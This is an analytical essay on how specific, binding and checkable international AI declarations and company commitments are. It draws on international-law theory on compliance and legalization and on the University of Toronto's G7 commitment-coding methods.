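# How specific and checkable are international AI declarations?

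## What these declarations are and what makes a commitment checkable

An international AI declaration is a text in which governments, companies or both state shared aims on artificial intelligence (AI) without creating legal duties. Such declarations are recent; 25 European countries signed one on AI cooperation in 2018. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes a UN advisory body that had seen "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" from governments, companies and international organisations by 2024.

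Most of these texts contain promises, for instance to test a model before release or to meet again next year. Some promises are worded so that an outsider could later check whether the signatories kept them, but many are not.

### Five kinds of text

A summit declaration comes out of a meeting of leaders or ministers and has no legal force. Officials negotiate the wording, and the governments that accept it sign. Companies have recently begun to sign alongside governments, as they did with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026.

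UN member states vote on General Assembly resolutions but do not sign them. All 193 states have a vote and none has a veto, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). Article 10 of the United Nations Charter says the Assembly "may make recommendations", which are not binding, according to United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024). Their weight is political and comes from every state having a seat. The recommendations on AI from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) are similar. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes both as political commitments by governments, with no legal duty behind them.

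A code of conduct lists practices for organisations that build or use AI, but those organisations need not write it themselves. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima Process code for developers of advanced AI. The G7 governments endorsed the code, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

In a company commitment, a firm makes a promise in its own name, often with a government as host. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. A promise of this kind creates no obligations under international law, but a company that breaks it risks its reputation, and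 in some countries a consumer regulator might treat the promise as misleading advertising.

A treaty does create legal duties, though in two steps. A government signs, and later ratifies, meaning that it formally accepts the text as law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. As of March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, 18 countries and the European Union had signed and none had ratified, so the treaty did not yet bind them. (The EU's own AI Act is different again. It is a regulation, and binds companies directly.)

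A declaration's title is a poor guide to what it is or how checkable its commitments are. The French presidency, the Dutch government and the Canadian prime minister published the agreement of 9 November 2026 under three different titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The wording also differs slightly, as only the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results.

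These are the main texts from 2018 to November 2026. The counts for the 2018 declaration and the OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts come from Golpayegani and colleagues.

| Date | Text | Signatories or adopting body |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Declaration of Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence | 25 European countries |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | 38 OECD members and eight other countries, as of March 2026 |
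| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Members of the G20 |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 countries |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | The G7 countries and the EU |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly, without a vote |
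| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at first, later 20 |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly, without a vote |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (treaty) | 18 countries and the EU, as of March 2026 |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly |
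| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly, without a vote |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries and international organisations |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch |
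| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November |

The date also matters for the lists of signatories. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders of 20 countries; a day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. For the Paris Call, the list from the Prime Minister of Canada has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and is marked as open to new endorsements. The list from Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI and the civil society groups, without explanation. Saving a copy of the list is therefore a useful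 first step for anyone who wants to hold a signatory to its commitments.

### Specific and checkable

Here, a commitment is a single statement in which the signatories promise to do something. Much of a typical declaration does other things, such as describing AI's dangers and potential benefits or welcoming earlier initiatives. The Call for Control consists largely of requests. Its signatories "call for" action by companies, governments and UN members, and no sentence begins with "we will".

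A commitment's specificity is how fully it states five things: an actor, an action, an object, a quantity or threshold, and a deadline. Joint texts often leave the actor unclear. In the Paris Call's commitment "we agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations", "we" includes both governments and companies, so a reader cannot tell which of them is responsible for publishing which findings.

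A commitment is checkable if an outsider could establish whether the signatories kept it. This requires a test for what counts as keeping it, and evidence that will be available to people outside the organisation. It also helps a great deal if someone is responsible for checking and if failure has a consequence, even one as mild as a bad grade in a published report. Without these, academics and campaigners sometimes check anyway, but that depends on somebody having the time and interest.

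A specific commitment usually comes with a test for success, which is why people tend to run the two properties together. They can come apart. Take an invented example:

> By 1 March 2027, each company will spend 500 staff hours on confidential tests of its newest model.

All five parts of specificity are there. But the timesheets and the results stay inside the company, so a firm that spent 500 hours and a firm that spent none would look the same from the street. Now another:

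> Each government will publish a web page about AI safety by 1 March 2027.

Anyone with a browser can check this commitment on 2 March. But it is nearly worthless, because most governments could meet it in an afternoon and some would already have done so.

### Binding strength and ambition

The web page example fails on ambition, which is how far a commitment requires a change from what the signatory would have done anyway. A precisely worded commitment can still require no change. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), a paper on international law by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, illustrates this with road signs. Suppose drivers normally go at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal. A sign that reads "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing, even though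 it is much more precise.

A procedural commitment is an undertaking to hold a meeting, create a body or publish a document, while a conduct commitment is about how signatories develop, test, use or restrain AI. Procedural commitments are often easy to make and to check, but they can also be ambitious. For example, few governments would find it easy to promise an international inspectorate with access to company laboratories, which would be a procedural commitment.

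Binding strength is how firmly the wording commits the signatory, on a scale that runs from "recognise" up to "will". It can vary within a single page. In the Paris Call, developers "commit" to disclose the known risks of their models, "acknowledge" the risk from people who strip out safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of internal risk management. Drafters can also weaken a firm verb with a hedge, a phrase that lets a signatory decide whether the commitment applies. In the same text, the developers' promise to support independent evaluation includes both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate".

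A strong verb does not make a promise specific. "We will make AI safe" has the strongest verb available but almost no detail. The strength of the verb also has no bearing on legal force. Abbott and colleagues point out that the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund are a binding treaty, yet one of them requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. They also note that the UN General Assembly, which cannot make law, has passed many declarations worded as unconditional duties.

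A reader can judge a declaration's specificity and binding strength from its text alone. Judging its checkability also requires some knowledge of what evidence will exist. Ambition is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the signatory would have done without the declaration, which a reader can't learn from the text.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and lawyers had a scheme for comparing international agreements long before the first AI declaration. Abbott and colleagues define "legalization" by three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

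Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties. It ranges from an unconditional duty in a text that the parties plainly intend as law to a statement in a text that the parties explicitly say they don't intend as law.

A precise rule defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. The scale for precision has five levels. At the highest, only narrow questions of interpretation remain. Lower levels cover rules that leave broad areas of discretion, then standards that make sense only when applied to a particular case. The lowest level is labelled "Impossible to determine whether conduct complies".

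Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scale for disputes ranges from courts with binding decisions at the high end to political bargaining alone at the low end. The scale for making and carrying out rules ranges from regulations with central enforcement to a forum for negotiations. On this second scale, public monitoring ranks above confidential monitoring.

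Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently, so rating each as high or low gives eight types of agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is high on obligation and precision and low on delegation. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord between the Eastern and Western blocs, is explicitly non-binding and delegates little, but it is fairly precise. The G7 is low on all three.

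More of one dimension may even mean less of another. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision can be a sign of low delegation. When governments met in 1998 to found the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to avoid a broad grant of authority, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime, which would leave the judges less to decide.

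AI declarations all rank low on obligation, almost by definition. The interesting variation is in precision and delegation. Precision corresponds loosely to being specific and having a test for success, and delegation to having someone assigned to check. The match is imperfect because a text can name a monitor without giving it anything to assess. The scheme does not cover ambition. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out how stringent a rule is and whether anyone complies with it, because otherwise nobody could use the scheme to study whether legalization improves compliance.

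### Why it matters whether anyone can check

National law contains many vague standards. A rule such as "do not drive recklessly" works because a court will eventually decide what "reckless" means. There is seldom such a court for agreements between states, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague norm is meant to govern mostly end up interpreting it themselves. Similarly, an AI company that has promised "appropriate" testing decides both what counts as appropriate and whether its own testing qualifies.

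No court will enforce a declaration, so any pressure to comply has to come from concern for reputation. For that pressure to work, someone must be able to show that a signatory broke a promise. If nobody can check a commitment, signatories have little reputational incentive to keep it, because they won't be blamed for breaking it or credited for keeping it.

There is still a reasonable case for vague texts. According to the entry *soft law* in an online guide to humanitarian law, international organisations often use vague terms to reach consensus, though precise recommendations can have an effect even without legal force. A vague text that everybody signs may also lead to a better one, but this defence depends on the later text being agreed. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortation, and governments followed it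 two years later with the detailed rules of the Montreal Protocol.

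## Theory: why precise commitments might be kept more often, or less

Scholars of international agreements have debated since the early 1990s why states keep their word, and their arguments make it far from obvious that a government is more likely to keep a promise that says exactly what to do and by when. The managerial school thinks that governments mostly intend to keep their agreements, and fail because of unclear wording, weak administration or lack of time. Its opponents, who stress enforcement, think that governments keep most agreements because most agreements require very little. Both camps wrote mainly about binding treaties, so their arguments apply only partly to AI declarations.

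### Unclear wording as a cause of failure

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, base the managerial account on the assumption that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. It is unclear, for example, whether Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should offset its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

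They do think the assumption is plausible. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule is cheaper than working out afresh whether to follow it. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their own interests in the first place, and they feel some duty to obey the law. (That last reason is weaker for a declaration, which isn't law.)

If states mostly mean to comply, most failures must have causes other than bad faith. Some states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report it without technical help. Some states need more time, since large economic changes take years, and an early check can make a state that is moving slowly look like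 it is cheating. In other cases, the wording of the commitment is unclear.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to put their early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory, but it gave no distance. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States did not react, which some observers thought encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty. A specific limit, such as 100 kilometres, would have left far less room for dispute.

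This suggests that signatories should keep precise commitments more often than vague ones that are equally hard to carry out, though Chayes and Chayes don't put it this way. Their account also explains why this difference might not show up in the data. When the wording is vague, much of what looks like a breach is a dispute in which both sides have a respectable case, and a detached observer often can't tell who is right. A scorer who gives signatories the benefit of the doubt will then count the commitment as kept, so vague wording could cause more failures while also hiding them.

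If governments miss commitments because they lack capacity or need more time, rich governments should do better than poor ones on the same commitment, and scores should rise as the years pass. Precision would not help much with either problem. For example, adding a date to a declaration would not give a government staff who can test an AI model.

### Keeping promises that cost little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with their treaties, but use a story about school orchestras to explain why this is not much of an achievement.

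A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. Her district's orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose what they play, and hers may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. She can learn almost nothing about the value of rehearsals from her count until she adjusts for the difficulty of the music.

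Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues want to adjust for ambition, which they call "depth of cooperation".

They use a simple model to show how the depth of an agreement affects the enforcement it needs. Two states each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is a threat to suspend the deal for a while, so deeper cuts need longer suspensions. In their numerical example, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but no threat, even to end cooperation forever, can protect a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend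 on the assumptions, but the general pattern is that shallow agreements need hardly any enforcement. A good compliance record without enforcement is therefore what one would expect if most agreements were shallow.

Some famous treaties look shallow on this measure. The first arms-limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The managerial school counts the Montreal Protocol as a success, but most of the cuts in CFC emissions that people credit to it came before it was ratified. Companies may have cut early because they expected a binding rule. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing what they would have done if they had expected no protocol, which nobody observed.

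Downs and colleagues also doubt that unclear wording explains the most serious breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s never defined "naval base" or "fortification", but it set precise limits on the weight of warships. Even so, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* came out 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced, and an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by the same margin. Precise limits did not restrain governments that wanted bigger ships. They did make breaches provable once somebody had the measurements, although the United States missed most of Japan's violations at the time.

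The history of oil tanker rules shows how much compliance with a precise rule can depend on whether it can be checked. From 1954 to 1978, international rules capped the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the cap by three to thirty times or more. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water instead. These cost money and reduced the room for cargo, but compliance was almost perfect. The cap was precise, but discharges in mid-ocean were hard to observe, whereas an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks. Port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The managerial school attributes the compliance to transparency, while Downs and colleagues attribute it to the threat of detention. Both were introduced together, so the case can't separate their effects. An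 AI declaration could make compliance similarly easy to check, but it has no penalty comparable to detention.

The enforcement account implies that compliance should fall as commitments require more, unless the penalties rise too. Precision has no fixed effect on this account, because compliance will be low if a precise commitment requires a lot and carries no penalty, but very high if it requires nothing. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives Russia's commitment under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example of a precise commitment that required nothing. The protocol measured each country's cuts against its 1990 emissions. Russia's emissions then fell as the Soviet economy collapsed, so by the protocol's measure it had already made huge reductions and did not need to change its conduct.

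### Ten governments

A compliance score can mislead badly. Consider a hypothetical case in which ten governments promise to "strengthen cooperation on testing AI models". Eight already planned to do so, and a scorer later rates nine as complying. Another ten promise to publish test results for at least three AI models by 1 December. Only three already planned to, and six do.

| | Vague commitment | Dated, quantified commitment |
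|---|---|---|
| Governments that signed | 10 | 10 |
| Would have acted anyway | 8 | 3 |
| Complied, according to the scorer | 9 | 6 |
| Compliance score | 90% | 60% |
| Changed their conduct | 1 | 3 |

The last row is the number of governments that complied minus the number that would have acted anyway, assuming that signing deterred no government from acting. The vague commitment has a much higher compliance rate, 90 percent to 60, but it changed the conduct of one government, compared with three for the specific commitment.

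Zaelke and Higdon, in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, define compliance as conformity between an actor's behaviour and a rule, whatever the motive. By that definition, the scorer is right to give all eight governments with existing plans full marks, but the score doesn't measure whether the promise made any difference.

Even the figure of one may be too high. "Strengthen cooperation" is so loose that the ninth government may have met it by sending an official to a workshop and changing nothing else. A government that promised to publish three sets of results would find it much harder to get credit without publishing them.

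Different numbers would change which commitment does better. If all ten governments had already scheduled their publications for November, the specific commitment would score 100 percent without changing any government's conduct, much like Russia's commitment under Kyoto. The result depends on the second row of the table, and real cases provide no data for that row. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when governments signed, or by extending the earlier trend, and they admit that either estimate is crude. Both are especially crude for AI, where a practice that was rare when governments signed may be routine a year later for reasons unrelated to any declaration.

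### Trading form against substance

Governments decide how firmly to commit as well as what to promise. They could attach courts, inspectors and penalties to every agreement, but they mostly don't. Guzman explains why in *The Design of International Agreements*. Features that make a promise more credible improve compliance because a state loses more by breaking it. But some violations will happen anyway, and the parties then bear a larger loss, so they weigh the extra compliance against the extra loss. Avoiding such losses is also one of the four explanations that Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer for why states choose non-binding agreements.

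Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three things that negotiators can adjust: whether the text is legally binding, how much change it demands, and how it provides for monitoring compliance and dealing with violations. A government that finds an agreement too risky can weaken any of them. It might insist on a treaty that requires little change, or accept demanding terms only if they are not legally binding.

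An international agreement can be legally binding but add little to existing plans, or be detailed but have no legal force. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on nuclear weapons that, according to the White House, codified reductions the two presidents had already announced. The Basel Accord of 1988 set detailed standards for the capital banks should hold, but the committee behind it says its conclusions have no legal force.

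If governments trade legal force for substance, signatories to AI declarations could promise more, and in more detail, than they would in a treaty, because they don't risk a lawsuit. Comparing binding and non-binding texts on the same subject would test this. If the declarations turn out to be less ambitious and less detailed as well as non-binding, their signatories have not made that trade.

Raustiala does not treat precision as a separate criterion in this scheme, arguing that precise rules are not inherently better and that the importance of precision depends on the mechanisms for review. AI declarations rarely have such mechanisms, so vagueness should weaken them more than it weakens a treaty with an active court.

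### The case for staying vague

Drafters often choose vague wording on purpose, and they have some good reasons, the most obvious being that it can attract more members. Raustiala observes that the states least likely to join an agreement are those that would have to change the most, and they may be the ones whose conduct matters most. A strict AI text signed by fifty countries that have no leading developer might do less good than a loose one signed by the two or three countries where most of the leading developers work. Downs and colleagues suspect that many demanding agreements have few members partly because of the need for depth, but they say they don't know whether states must choose between depth and broad membership.

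Another reason is that nobody knows what the technology will look like. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make that law harder to apply to new technologies. The Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, has about 350 words. It survived five decades of new weapons because governments kept reading it broadly, and a state with a new weapon had to accept the restriction or look like a violator.

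Detailed rules are easier to sidestep. Chayes and Chayes point out that listing some things implies permission for the rest, and that precision "generates loopholes", as in the American tax code. World trade rules, for instance, prohibited import quotas. When the Nixon administration wanted less Japanese steel in the American market, its lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", so there was no official quota. An AI commitment could fail in the same way. A promise to test every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less.

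Still, this argument holds only if someone reads the vague words broadly. Governments did that with the Geneva Protocol, but the Soviet Union read "periphery" in the way that suited its radars. A company that interprets its own AI promises can also choose the reading that suits it.

The remaining argument is that a vague text can be a first step towards a stricter one, as the Vienna Convention was for ozone. Chayes and Chayes describe several environmental agreements that became stricter over time. A 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution was only a general agreement to cooperate. Its members added limits on sulphur emissions in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. The ozone agreements moved faster. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it completely by the same year.

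Ghafele and Mercer (2011), in *'Not Starting in Sixth Gear'*, make a similar case for the UN Global Compact, arguing that it began with almost the softest rules possible and gradually firmed them up. The Compact is closer to the AI commitments because its members are companies. A company joins by filling in an online form and sending the UN Secretary-General a letter in support of ten broad principles. Critics call the Compact a public relations exercise. BP had been a member since 2000, and when its oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Compact responded with a "statement of concern".

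People pick these success stories because they succeeded, so a fair test would also count the vague texts that led nowhere, which are easy to forget. Even in the ozone case, the rules tightened as scientists came to agree on the damage that CFCs do, so the evidence may have had more effect than the convention. Soft texts also do not always lead to firm ones. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other.

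If vagueness works as its defenders hope, vague texts should attract more signatories, and later texts in the same series should be more specific than earlier ones. Vague texts could easily attract more signatories without leading to more specific texts, in which case they would achieve little beyond wide participation.

### Signatories choose their own wording

Suppose a researcher collects hundreds of commitments and finds that signatories kept those with deadlines 15 percentage points more often. That finding alone wouldn't justify advising every summit host to add deadlines, because the deadlines weren't assigned at random. Governments negotiated the wording of each promise while knowing a good deal about whether they would keep it. This is the same selection problem that the school board member faced.

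The resulting bias could run in either direction. Officials readily accept a date for something already in the budget, which would make precise commitments look better than they are. But a determined host may use its influence to get numbers into the hardest commitments, where failure is most likely, and this would make precise commitments look worse. Selection also affects who signs. A strict text may attract only governments that already meet it, so its high score would be due to who signed it rather than how it was worded. Without knowing which of these effects is largest, we can't tell whether the 15 points overstate or understate the effect of precision.

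Medical trials solve this problem by assigning treatments at random, but summits are unlikely to set deadlines that way. The next best method is to compare commitments that are alike except in wording, such as two promises by the same government on the same subject. Researchers can match the government, subject and year from public records. Matching ambition is much harder, because it requires the information in the table's missing row.

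Downs and colleagues suggest studying the failures. They reason that selection distorts the set of broken promises less than the set of all promises, because the agreements that governments sign but are tempted to break will produce more than their share of violations. Examining why a particular government missed a particular deadline can therefore be informative even when an average score is not. It can at least show whether the government misunderstood the promise, lacked the means to keep it, or never meant to keep it.

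## How researchers turn a declaration into numbers

A researcher who wants to find out whether governments keep dated promises more often than undated ones first needs a list of promises and a rule for which ones count as dated. Summit declarations rarely number their commitments, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence contains three commitments, one or none.

The University of Toronto has the most developed set of rules. Its G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members kept their summit promises. The coders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which also covers the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The coders' choices can affect a score as much as a government's actions.

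### Cutting the text into commitments

Coders first divide the text into separate commitments. They look for instruments, which are actions leaders will take, and outcomes, which are the goals of those actions. One of the manual's examples is a pledge to depend less on imported energy through conservation and alternative energy sources. It has one outcome and two instruments, and coders count it as two commitments.

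The word "and" usually splits a sentence into separate commitments, unless the two halves are very similar, while "or" never does. A list after "including" doesn't automatically split it either. For example, the G20's 2016 promise to tackle all sources of terrorist financing counts as one commitment, even though it gave seven examples, from extortion to kidnapping for ransom.

At the G7's 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in developing AI. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts this promise as three of the summit's 24 commitments on AI. A drafter can therefore raise a summit's total by making a list longer, which is a good reason not to treat the number of commitments as a measure of what a summit achieved.

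Toronto's own totals differ slightly. For the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, Kirton gives 149 commitments, the manual gives 150, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) give 148 in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. A difference of one or two hardly affects an average. Splitting sentences into separate commitments causes a larger statistical problem. A dated sentence with three items becomes three dated commitments, which governments will probably keep or break together, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its result.

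### Five tests

A statement has to pass five tests to count as a commitment. It must be discrete, in the sense just described. It must be precise enough for someone to identify and measure what the leaders promised. It must bind the members politically, concern the future, and commit the members themselves rather than somebody else.

The last test depends on who issues the declaration. "NATO should" counts as a commitment from the G7, whose members have the dominant influence in NATO, but not from BRICS, which has no members in NATO. The test for future action excludes anything leaders merely "welcome". It includes promises to continue existing work, on the theory that an old commitment would fade if leaders stopped repeating it.

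The precision test matters most for research on specificity. Goals such as "peace", "prosperity" or "well-being" usually fail it when they stand alone. "Growth" passes, because people take it to mean economic growth and measure it by gross domestic product. The coders remove the vaguest sentences before they score anything, so researchers who use Toronto's data can compare specific promises only with moderately vague ones.

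The filter also lets vague statements through. In the first of the 20 Kananaskis commitments that Toronto scored, the leaders reiterate their commitment to "peace and stability in the Middle East", which apparently qualified because it names a region.

### Verbs

Coders decide whether a statement is politically binding mostly from its verb. The manual sorts verbs into three columns. "Commit", "agree", "pledge", "will" and "intend" make a statement a commitment. "Encourage", "promote", "support" and "should" sometimes do, depending on context. "Welcome", "urge", "note" and "recognize the importance" do not. "Call on" does only if the members control whoever they are calling on.

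Under these rules, a coder would remove much of the Call for Control of September 2026, but could keep the requests that its signatories address to governments like themselves. In the Paris Call, the coder would keep the passage in which developers "commit" to disclosing known risks and remove the one in which they "recognize" the importance of internal risk management.

Coders then rate each surviving verb as high or low binding, but the manual gives conflicting instructions for some verbs. One passage tells coders to treat every verb in the first column, which includes "agree", as strong. A separate list from 2020 puts "agree" among the weak verbs, and a dictionary note describes it as moderate. Toronto coded "agree" as low when it applied the scheme to G20 climate commitments. "Promote" is weak according to its column but strong according to a passage from March 2026. The conflict over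 "agree" affects the Paris Call, whose signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. This is one of the text's more concrete promises, but it could be rated high or low binding depending on which passage the coder follows.

The March 2026 passage, by John Kirton, also uses the verb to measure ambition. A commitment is ambitious if its verb implies that members will do more than before, as "adopt", "build" and "dismantle" do, and unambitious if the verb is "continue", "reaffirm", "support" or "develop a roadmap". This method is quick, and coders could probably apply it fairly consistently. But it can't detect when a government promises to "adopt" a policy it was about to adopt anyway, which is the main thing a measure of ambition should detect.

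Kirton's first result overstates the gap in compliance between the ambitious and unambitious Kananaskis commitments. He reports that by December 2025 members had complied 78 percent with the ambitious ones and only 35 percent with the unambitious ones, which he calls perhaps paradoxical, but his formula halves the compliance score of every unambitious commitment as a penalty. Without the penalty, compliance with the unambitious commitments was about 70 percent, so the gap was about eight percentage points. The 70 percent figure also fits the overall average of 75 percent, since 12 of the 20 commitments were ambitious and 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 70 is just under 75.

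### Compliance catalysts

A compliance catalyst is a feature within a commitment that may affect whether members keep it, such as a deadline or a named organisation. Coders score each catalyst 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, however many times it appears. *List of Compliance Catalysts* (Kirton and Kokotsis, 2018) includes 23 catalysts, and the current manual has a similar set.

Several catalysts correspond closely to specificity. A "target" is a set goal, percentage or number. There are two timetable catalysts, one for deadlines within a year and one for later deadlines. "Money mobilized" means that a commitment states a sum, and "specified agent" means that it names a body through which members will act. Three other catalysts concern checking. Members can promise to monitor themselves, promise to review progress at a later summit, or ask an international organisation to monitor their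 compliance.

Some definitions are generous. "Full implementation" of a named initiative counts as a numerical target, because "full" means 100 percent. A promise to "increase financial support" counts as money mobilized even if it gives no figure. A reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals counts as a multi-year timetable, because those goals are widely known to have a 2030 deadline. G20 leaders said at New Delhi in 2023 that they would promote responsible AI for achieving these goals, so their promise counts as having a timetable even though few readers would see a deadline in it.

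Definitions have also changed over time. Kirton and Kokotsis list "by the next summit" as an example of a multi-year timetable, but the 2026 manual lists it as an example of a deadline within a year. Studies that used different definitions may therefore disagree about the effect of short deadlines partly because they counted different things.

Researchers also add up the codes for each commitment. The total is a poor measure of specificity because a passing mention of the private sector counts as much as a deadline.

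### Two sentences, coded

The first sentence comes from the AI statement that G7 leaders issued at Kananaskis in June 2025. The leaders "task relevant Ministers" to carry forward a set of energy promises by "delivering a workplan on AI and energy, before the end of this year". The leaders say this should include working with international and industry partners on continuing data analysis.

The second is from the G20 leaders' declaration at New Delhi in September 2023, which the G20 Research Group keeps online. The leaders wrote that they would "work together to promote international cooperation" and "further discussions on international governance for AI". Their three aims were to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks.

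The workplan sentence counts as one commitment because the data analysis comes after the word "including". It passes the tests easily, since a workplan either exists or it doesn't, the action lies in the future, and the ministers belong to the members' own governments. The only doubt is over "task", which is in none of the three columns. The Toronto researchers evidently accept it, since Kirton calls this sentence a commitment.

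The New Delhi sentence is harder to divide because it has three aims and two actions. A coder who followed the Charlevoix example might count two commitments or three. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, treat it as one commitment with a single target and two components. They also read "further" as a verb meaning "help forward", although "further discussions" could simply mean more discussions. The sentence has a firm verb, a future action and a clear "we", but it passes the precision test only if "international cooperation" is measurable.

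The table applies the manual's definitions of the catalysts to both sentences. Toronto did not assign these codes. A coder could defend the numbers in brackets with a looser reading, or by following the manual's instruction to consider the surrounding paragraph.

| Catalyst | What earns a 1 | G7 workplan | G20 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A set goal, percentage or number | 0 | 0 |
| Timetable, one year or less | A short deadline | 1 | 0 |
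| Timetable, multi-year | A later deadline | 0 | 0 (1) |
| Money mobilized | A sum, or more financial support | 0 | 0 |
| Specified agent | A named body that will help carry it out | 0 | 0 |
| Ministers | A group of ministers | 1 | 0 |
| Private sector | Work with business or industry | 1 | 0 |
| Self-monitoring | Members will monitor or report on their own actions | 0 | 0 |
| Remit mandate | Leaders will review progress later | 0 | 0 |
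| Accountability request | An international organisation will monitor compliance | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance | Someone will monitor the issue to collect data | 0 (1) | 0 |
| Past summit | A mention of an earlier summit | 0 | 0 (1) |
| International law | A treaty, or internationally recognised principles | 0 | 0 (1) |
| Nine others | For example, civil society or a named region | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 (4) | 0 (3) |

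Under strict coding, the workplan sentence has three catalysts and the New Delhi pledge has none, which matches most people's sense of which is more specific. But the lines after the pledge mention the G20's 2019 AI Principles and the Sustainable Development Goals. A coder who includes those lines can count three catalysts for the pledge too, which makes the two scores equal.

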